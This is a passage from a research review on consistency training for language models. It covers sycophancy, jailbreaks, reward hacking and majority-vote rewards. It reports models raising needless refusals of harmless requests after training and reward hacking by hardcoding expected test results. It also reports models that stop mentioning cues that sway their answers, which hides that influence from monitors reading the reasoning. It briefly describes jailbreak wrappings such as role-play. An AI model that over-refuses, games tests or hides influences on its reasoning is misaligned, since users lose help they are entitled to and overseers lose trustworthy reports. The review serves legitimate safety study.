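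None of these methods can detect some changes in accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such estimators commonly assume that the inputs may change but the relation between input and label doesn't. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the model's accuracy changes even though the scans, the model's outputs and their stability all stay the same.

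### A strong correlation with a weak signal

Researchers usually judge label-free estimators by how closely the score follows accuracy over many test sets. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, for example, use R² and rank correlation to evaluate a score based on how strongly a training step would change the network's last layer. Neither measure depends on whether the score can identify a single wrong prediction. Three imaginary models show how far apart the two can be:

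| Model | Accuracy | Right predictions that stay the same | Wrong predictions that stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Average stability is perfectly correlated with accuracy across the models. Within each model, however, wrong answers are as stable as right ones, so stability has an AUROC of 0.5. A similar pattern occurs if a weaker model or blurrier images make all predictions less stable, not only the wrong ones.

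Average stability can also rank models by accuracy when the stability of individual predictions is almost useless for choosing which ones to send to a person. Suppose that in every model 95% of right predictions and 85% of wrong ones stay the same under a perturbation. Stability then separates right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. But a model with 10% errors has an average stability of 94%, and one with 30% errors has 92%. With 10,000 images, chance variation in each average is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the two-point difference is easy to detect.

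The calculation works only if the two survival rates are the same for every model, and training can change them. Deng, Gould and Zheng found that 14 networks trained with strong augmentation followed the usual trend on ordinary photographs and artistic renditions but departed from it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often mislabel. They also warn that networks built to ignore rotation may not fit the trend for rotation. A model trained on a stability loss could have the same problem, because that training raises stability directly, whether or not accuracy also rises.

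Too little training can also make the score misleading. Kalita and Singh stopped training the final layer of one network after 50 steps, when it was 79.3% accurate and had an average confidence of only 25.5%. Its consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of the fully trained version, which was 92.1% accurate.

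## Training language models to ignore changes in the prompt

A language model can answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user adds "I think it's B". Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. A model may also refuse a direct request for help with a bomb but comply when the user asks for a realistic story about building one, which is a jailbreak. In both cases, the original question or request is the clean prompt, and the version with added text is the wrapped prompt, which serves as the perturbed copy.

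The model usually gives a better answer to the clean prompt, so that answer can serve as the target for the wrapped prompt. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of language models, including confident wrong answers and excessive tailoring to the user, come from judging each output separately. They propose consistency across prompts as a common training goal.

### Copying the clean answer

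Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a simple version of this training, BCT for short. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its step-by-step reasoning and its answer, whether right or wrong.
2. Add a cue to the question that favours one of the options, chosen at random.
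3. Fine-tune the model to produce the recorded response to the question with the cue.

The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the recorded response. The recorded responses stay fixed during training, which prevents collapse onto a constant answer. The random choice in step 2 matters too, because if the cue always favoured a wrong option, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests.

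Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 examples in which the user suggests an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on new tasks and eight other kinds of cue. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on its own answers to clean prompts. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

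| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The benefit carried over to most new cues, but not to changes in the order of the options, which add no text to ignore. It didn't carry over to rewording either. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings, the entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

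The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about as much as in the control. Accuracy on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model had become somewhat too likely to ignore what users write.

### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). It acts on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model holds for each token and updates at every layer. One training step runs as follows:

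1. Process the clean prompt with the original model and record the residual stream at every layer.
2. Process the wrapped prompt with the model in training and record the same numbers.
3. Find the longest run of tokens with which both prompts end.
4. Average the squared distance between the two records over these tokens and all layers, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

With h for the residual stream at token t and layer l, θ for the current weights and θ₀ for the original ones, the loss is

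L = mean over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_θ₀(clean)‖²

The model generates no answer during this training. If the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5" and the wrapped prompt puts "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front of it, the shared ending is the whole question. If the cue comes last, the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt, which leaves far fewer token positions to match. Matching all token positions, not only those in the shared ending, made training unstable.

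Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked that the activations mattered. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided sycophantic answers 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations in a single layer gave only 65%, so in training they matched all the layers.

After training, the two methods were about equally good at reducing sycophancy. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer that the user had suggested:

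| Model | Original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of these models, had the least room to improve. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 90.3% to 87.8% with ACT and to 89.1% with BCT. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, accuracy fell to 66.4%. This strongly supports using the model's own answers as targets.

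BCT and ACT produce similar results but change the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

### Jailbreaks and wrongly refused requests

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in role-play, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless ones. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples per model. They then measured how often the model fulfilled harmful requests and how often it answered harmless requests that merely look harmful:

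| Model and training | Harmful fulfilled: ClearHarm | Harmful fulfilled: WildguardTest | Harmless answered: XSTest | Harmless answered: WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| with ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| with BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| with ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
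| with BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks, but on WildJailbreak it raised Gemini's rate of wrongly refused requests from about 2% to 27%. This is probably because every training target was a refusal, so a model could lower its loss by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks to the training data would fix this, but they didn't test it. They also note that milder BCT settings reduce helpfulness less. The harmless test sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, all chosen to look suspicious, so the increase in wrong refusals is probably much smaller for ordinary users.

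The model's own answers were not clearly the best targets here. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on refusals from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, it still answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, although it also fulfilled 11.2% of the harmful requests in ClearHarm.

### Cues that still work but go unmentioned

The clean response in BCT never mentions the cue, because the clean prompt doesn't contain one. Training the model to copy that response therefore penalises any mention of the cue, even a useful one such as "the user seems to prefer B". *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined questions on which a cue still moved the model to the suggested wrong answer. After BCT, both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mentioned the cue much less often in these cases. A control trained only on clean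 prompts kept mentioning it about as often as before, so the consistency objective caused the change. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning is therefore less likely to notice when a cue still influences its answer.

Their alternative, rate matching, makes only the final choice consistent. It samples many responses to each version of a question and computes p, the share that choose the suggested option on the wrapped prompt, and p₀, the same share on the clean prompt. Each wrapped response then earns the reward

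r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested option and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

For Llama, rate matching reduced the influence of cues absent from training as much as BCT did. It also reduced their influence on GPT-OSS-20B, for which BCT gave no significant average improvement. Both models mentioned these cues about as often as before, or more often, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the training cue less. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 128 responses to each version of every question.

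### Models that already misbehave

All of these experiments used models whose clean answers were mostly acceptable. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when they are not. Both work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes consistency training in its research agenda as potentially useful for tasks where correct answers are hard to obtain, but warns that some such methods could lead to misalignment.

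Africa and Mani started from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to misbehave in one of four ways, which gave 108 models:

- **Reward hacking** means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad answer, here risky financial advice.
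- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an irrelevant pattern, here treating restaurant reviews that mention the ambience as positive.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs and measured the change in misbehaviour. Two were ACT and BCT. The other five fine-tune the model on answers that it generates itself. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three answers. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the answer in another format, self-refinement has the model revise a draft, and self-rewarding adds the model's own score to each answer. (Rewards for agreeing with the majority answer are the subject of the next section.)

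The table gives the average change in percentage points for models with up to 20 billion parameters. The first row shows the average rate of misbehaviour beforehand.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
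| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Plain self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text also gives smaller reductions in reward hacking, 21.5 points for diverse decoding and 9.9 points for self-refinement. Judging by the run counts, those averages probably include two runs on 70-billion-parameter models, where reward hacking increased.

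ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs and BCT in 19 of 20. But ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.26).

The control fine-tunes the model on one of its own answers to each prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, without scoring or comparing answers. It left sycophancy almost unchanged, while the five answer-generating methods raised it by 4.1 points on average. So training a sycophantic model on its own answers isn't enough to make it more sycophantic. The comparison is fairly imprecise, though. When Africa and Mani paired runs with the same model and random seed, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control.

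The increase also depended on the starting model. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to continue text, the five answer-generating methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. For the instruction-tuned version, which developers had further trained to be a helpful assistant, the average change was −0.2 points. This comparison covers one pair of models and leaves out ACT and BCT.

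### When the clean answer is the problem

The two sets of results are compatible because BCT trains a model to repeat whatever it originally did on the clean prompt. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped ones. Perfectly successful training lowers the rate on wrapped prompts to 5%. If the model misbehaves on 80% of clean prompts instead, the same training raises the rate on wrapped prompts from 60% to 80%. The loss doesn't measure whether the original behavior was good. To avoid training a model to be "consistently *unsafe*", Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts to which it originally gave safe answers. A later section covers the same problem in question answering, where errors can persist when the question is reworded.

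Africa and Mani explain their sycophancy result by arguing that their models' clean answers were often already sycophantic. Their published example doesn't fit this explanation well, because its clean prompt asks the model to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and includes no opinion for the model to agree with.

Lost ability may be part of the explanation. After ACT and BCT, the models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. A model that weak may fail at reward hacking because it fails at most tasks, and it may confirm a wrong divisor because it can't work out the right one. This study's BCT also differs from the original because, according to the appendix, it matches next-token predictions position by position at the end of the two prompts instead of training on a recorded response. When the prompts are worded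 differently, this can compare predictions for unrelated words, which might have caused some of the damage.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, provide cleaner evidence that the target matters. They fine-tuned models on harmful data under a system prompt that described the bad behaviour. The models then behaved well without that prompt and badly with it. Using the good answers as targets, BCT reduced the misbehaviour under the prompt to nearly zero.

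In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its average frustration score, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. A target can therefore improve responses to the prompts used in training but cause harm on other prompts. BCT on jailbreaks had the useful side effect of cutting sycophancy by more than half. However, it left the success rate of jailbreaks at 51%, well above the 11% that Irpan and colleagues reached with the same model. The method's success therefore seems to depend heavily on the training examples and attacks.

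### Brittle and coherent misbehaviour

Africa and Mani propose a more general explanation for why reward hacking fell and sycophancy rose. In their account, pressure to be consistent discourages reward hacking because it takes many different forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing the test cases. The same pressure reinforces sycophancy, which follows the single simple rule of agreeing with the user.

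To test this, they gave the same prompts to an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model and compared the answers. The answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but it measures how much two models differ, not how stable one model is under perturbation. The sycophancy prompts were also all about greatest common divisors, which leaves little room for answers to vary.

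The results for larger models are harder to explain. In the 70-billion-parameter models, the answer-generating methods raised reward hacking by 23 points on average, and none of the ten runs reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out their exploits more coherently. But emergent misalignment fell by 22 points in the same models, though one would expect larger models to be more coherently misaligned too.

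Their other explanation is a shift in the training distribution, where the answers used for fine-tuning differ as a whole from those the model normally gives. The main alternative is selection, which means picking the worse or better of several answers to the same prompt. Let η(s) be the share of answers with score s that misbehave. Choosing the highest-scoring of k answers raises the typical score, so it increases misbehaviour if η rises with s and reduces it if η falls. If η is flat, selection has no effect on misbehaviour.

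In most cases, η was nearly flat. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the share ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten groups of answers sorted by score. If the share changed steadily with the score, choosing the best of three random answers would move the rate of reward hacking by two or three points, far less than the changes Africa and Mani observed.

Further experiments on the base Llama 3.1 8B model also suggest that selecting among candidate answers does not explain the reduction in reward hacking. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one candidate answer but by only 7.3% with sixteen. The source of the answers mattered more. Replacing half of them with answers from another 8-billion-parameter Llama model increased the average reduction from 19.5% to 39.0%. Using answers from the stronger 70-billion-parameter model lowered the average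 reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%.

Plain self-training, the control, reduced reward hacking more than three of the five answer-generating methods did, which supports the distribution-shift explanation. But that explanation can't account for the much larger effects of diverse decoding, BCT and ACT.

Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to scoring and selection, because plain self-training did not increase it. But the curves they found for sycophancy were also nearly flat, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Moreover, the two answer-generating methods with the largest increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, don't choose between candidate answers in the main experiments. Self-refinement rewrites a draft and self-rewarding adds a score, so both change the form of the training answers. A distribution shift could therefore have caused the rise in sycophancy too, although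 no experiment isolates it.

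## Rewarding language models for agreeing with themselves

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. A researcher can therefore measure consistency by asking the same question repeatedly. The methods in earlier sections mostly vary the input, but here only the model's random choices vary, much as in the 2016 dropout experiment on handwritten digits.

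Rewording a question shows whether the answer depends on the phrasing, and repeated sampling shows how strongly the model favours an answer under one phrasing. Answers such as numbers or formulas have no meaningful average, so a vote selects the most common one instead. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six wrong answers 10% of the time each, a vote over 64 samples is almost always right. When the model favours a wrong answer, more samples make the result more reliably wrong, as with averaging over copies.

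### Majority vote as a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned this vote into a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the unlabelled test questions themselves. One step runs as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to a question, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
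3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
5. Adjust the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.

The updated model then produces the votes for the next step. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) takes a vote over 64 responses and trains on 32 of them. The "majority" answer is the one with the most votes, which can be far fewer than half.

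*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty training rewards, reports that in early work Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. But this model is a poor test case. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, another common benchmark, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of the problems in training. Even random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones.

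### Ten sampled answers

Gupta and Joshi also cite a result from the *TTRL* paper that helps explain why voting can work. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer should get a reward of 0 and does unless it matches the majority.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the model gives ten answers:

| Answers | Majority label | Correct rewards |
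|---|---|---|
| 12 four times, six wrong answers once each | Right | 10 of 10 |
| 7 twice, eight other wrong answers once each | Wrong | 8 of 10 |
| 7 three times, 12 twice, five other wrong answers once each | Wrong | 5 of 10 |
| 7 nine times, 12 once | Wrong | 0 of 10 |

When the majority answer is wrong, only responses that give that answer or the right answer receive incorrect rewards. If these two answers make up shares w and c of the group, the share of correct rewards is 1 − w − c. To reach 92% overall with 37% correct labels, about 87% of the rewards must be correct on the questions with wrong labels, so the majority answer and the right answer together made up only about 13% of the responses to those questions.

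Accurate rewards don't guarantee a useful update, though. In the second row of the table, true labels would give every response a reward of 0, so all the advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Majority voting gives the two 7s an advantage of +2 and the other eight answers −0.5. Eight rewards are correct, but the only answer the update makes more likely is wrong. In the third row, the update also makes the right answer less likely. On a single question, voting can only reinforce the answer the model already gives most often, so any improvement on questions where that answer is wrong must come from training on other questions.

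### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why a wrong label has little effect on its own question. All questions share the same weights, and each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of questions. In batches of at least 64, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels do harm mainly when many of them push the weights in the same direction.

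Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. The first part only makes the step longer or shorter, while the second changes its direction. Let R be the length of the sideways part relative to the true-label update, B the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with wrong labels. Let ρ_g be the average cosine between the true-label gradients of two questions, and ρ_e the same for the errors. If individual errors and gradients have about the same length, then

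R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

With half the labels wrong and ρ_g = 0.02, the formula gives these values of R:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a shared direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,560 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors largely cancel in a big batch, even when half the labels are wrong. But larger batches can't remove errors that share a direction, because those add up as fast as the useful signal.

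In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had an average cosine of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. The cosine between majority-vote errors was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. In the first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions for which some responses were right. To first order, the majority-vote update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these questions.

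Wilson and colleagues also tested the explanation by flipping a share of the true rewards, either at random or by a fixed rule that picked the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The share was the same in both cases. The table shows the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the true-label update, corrected for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

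| Rewards flipped | At random | By response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At an error rate of about 30%, the rule pushed the model away from the right answers, while random flips at the same rate still moved it toward them. This is good evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. It also suggests that voting should fail on, for example, misconceptions that affect many questions in the same way.

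Training on some questions also corrected the majority answer on others. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps on a separate set of problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. True labels still did better in the long run. Across all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true labels raised it to 84.5%. The training runs were short and used only one model, from a family that can improve even with random rewards.

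### Comparing answers to related questions

An agreement reward can also compare answers to different versions of a question. *The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that takes majority votes across reworded problems. The paper's own method uses questions about photographs, and some of its changes are meant to reverse the answer. For example, mirroring a photograph turns "the lamp is left of the chair" from true to false, and swapping the lamp and the chair in the question reverses the answer again.

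For each true-or-false question, the method works as follows:

1. Alter the image, the question or both at random, and work out whether the right answer should stay the same or flip.
2. Sample eight answers to each version.
3. Pair each answer to one version with an answer to the other, choosing the pairing with the fewest consistent pairs.
4. Give both answers in a pair a reward of 1 if they have the required relationship and 0 if they don't.
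5. Update the model on both sets of answers.

The pairing in step 3 reduces the reward for agreeing by chance. A model that guesses at random would earn an average reward of 0.5 with random pairs but only about 0.2 with these pairs. In tests on four types of question, average accuracy was 76.8% with this pairing and 74.7% with random pairs.

Because some changes reverse the answer, a model that says "true" to everything loses reward, unlike the classifier that always predicted "cat". However, a model that gets every answer backwards is perfectly consistent, so the method relies on the model being right more often than wrong before training. The trained model's initial accuracy was 60.6%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

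Uscidda and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text, on questions about left and right, depth, size and relative distance. It reached 83.8% with the consistency reward and 86.5% with true labels. When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, training on labels was still slightly better than the consistency reward, at 84.1%, but it fell to 82.6% with 20% flipped and 76.4% with 40%. Label training therefore becomes worse than the consistency reward somewhere between 10% and 20% label noise. They expect this to happen at a lower noise level in practice because real labelling errors tend to be correlated, which fits the results with flips by response length.

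They also tried the method on counting objects, where it scored 68.3%, compared with 68.8% for true labels. This is weaker evidence because the score gives partial credit for near misses, and a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, since none of the changes alters the right count. If the counts from two to five were equally common, a model that always answered "three" would score 71%.

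### When agreement replaces accuracy

Majority voting on a fixed question does not penalise a constant answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Qwen2.5-3B, trained by majority vote on science questions. After 846 steps, the model answered 0 both to a question about how much sugar a solution needs and to one about the top speed of a wheel. All the sampled responses agreed, so each earned the full reward of 1. The right answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, still appeared in the reasoning just before the final 0, so the model could evidently still work them out.

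In the same study, this model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested with majority voting, only those with extra mathematical training improved and stayed stable.

Collapse can be less obvious than a constant 0. Gupta and Joshi report a run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He and colleagues, 2026) in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising. In that study, every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse when training used a large set of questions. Even in the most stable settings, collapse came after roughly 1,000 steps. In another run their survey covers, the accuracy of sampled responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

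The ten-answer example shows how this can happen even if no majority label changes. At first, wrong answers are scattered, so a wrong majority label makes only a few rewards wrong. Training gradually concentrates the responses on the majority answer. Once all ten responses agree, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, so the share of correct rewards falls to the share of correct labels. With the starting figures from the *TTRL* paper, it would fall from 92% to 37%.

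Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, observed this concentration while training Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. The majority's share of the votes rose much faster with majority labels than with true ones. It soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The final accuracies were far apart:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
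| Majority vote | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| True labels for the test questions | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

The last row is an upper limit, since the model trains on the correct answers to the questions it is tested on. Still, at least for this model, the gap contradicts Zuo and colleagues' claim that majority voting closely matches this kind of training.

A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of samples and another in 20%. If training moves these rates to 100% and 0%, average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second question.

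### How a question locks into an answer

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model settles on one answer to a question. Suppose eight samples on a multiple-choice question give four votes for B, three for D and one for A. In the simplest mathematical model, each answer has its own logit. If the most common answer has a share f of the votes, its logit rises in proportion to f(1 − f), and the logit of any other answer with vote share s falls in proportion to f · s. Here B's logit rises by 0.25 units, while D's falls by 0.19 and A's by 0.06. If the next eight samples give four votes for D and three for B, the gap between the logits of B and D returns to its original value.

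While B and D are close, chance therefore decides which one gains. Once B has a clear lead, it wins most of the votes, and each win extends the lead. Hwang and colleagues prove that, for small training steps, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the initial gap. In one simulated example, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. The last change of leader usually came long before either answer became nearly certain.

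In a real network, the probabilities of all the answers depend on the same weights, so lowering the probability of A can also lower that of B or D. The leading answer more closely linked to the trailing answers loses more probability, which can determine the winner when the leaders are close. A simulation that measured these links before training predicted the eventual winner better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

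Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In runs continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. These experiments used multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, so lock-in may work differently when a model writes out long reasoning first.

This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which training corrected 13 wrong majority answers. Repetition probably explains the difference. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps on at most 6,656 of 29,000 problems, so their model probably saw no problem twice, and they measured the corrections on problems outside the training set. Test-time training returns to the same few questions. Liao and colleagues, for example, trained for 80 episodes on AIME 2024. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can build up when a model revisits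 the same questions.

### Remedies for wrong majorities

Some remedies use only the model's own answers. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, reward the majority answer only when agreement meets a strict standard, and use negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding minority answers, which may include the right one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training should account for how reliable the vote is on each question.

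Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which nearly all responses agree, and weight votes by the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, these changes raised average accuracy on the three benchmarks in the table above from 51.6% to 53.8%, still far below the 78.7% reached with true labels. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such methods delay collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong majority, because they add no outside information.

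It also matters which model supplies the votes. Wilson and colleagues relabelled responses from step 20 using majority answers from the original model. These labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's (33% correct compared with 35%), but the useful part of the update was only 63% as large as with true labels, compared with 98% when the current model supplied the labels. Freezing the labels to try to prevent collapse would therefore make the useful part of the update considerably smaller.

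Training the model beforehand can also help. Llama 3.2 3B usually failed under majority voting, but Rahman and colleagues got substantial gains after first training it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Voting did not produce these gains when the second stage used only final solutions. This remedy needs labels at an earlier stage, because Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning that led to correct answers.

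Tool checks bring in evidence during training itself. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns each response's calculations into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the response's answer. A response that passes gets extra votes. If five responses give 7 and three give 12, the plain majority is 7. If one of the 12s passes the check and counts as four votes, 12 wins by six votes to five. The rest of the training is unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500:

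| Model | Before training | Majority vote | With tool checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.0% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 3.1% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 23.1% | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The checks helped every model, but much less than majority voting had. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed were correct. Extra votes still helped despite this, but discarding every response that failed the check made results worse.

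A stricter method in the survey rewards the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, accepts a proof of it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this method matched training with true labels for three models, and for one of them the two averages were 35.40 and 35.56. The method can still accept a wrong answer if software mistranslates the question into Lean, because Lean then checks a proof of the wrong statement. About 84.5% of the answers the method accepted were correct.

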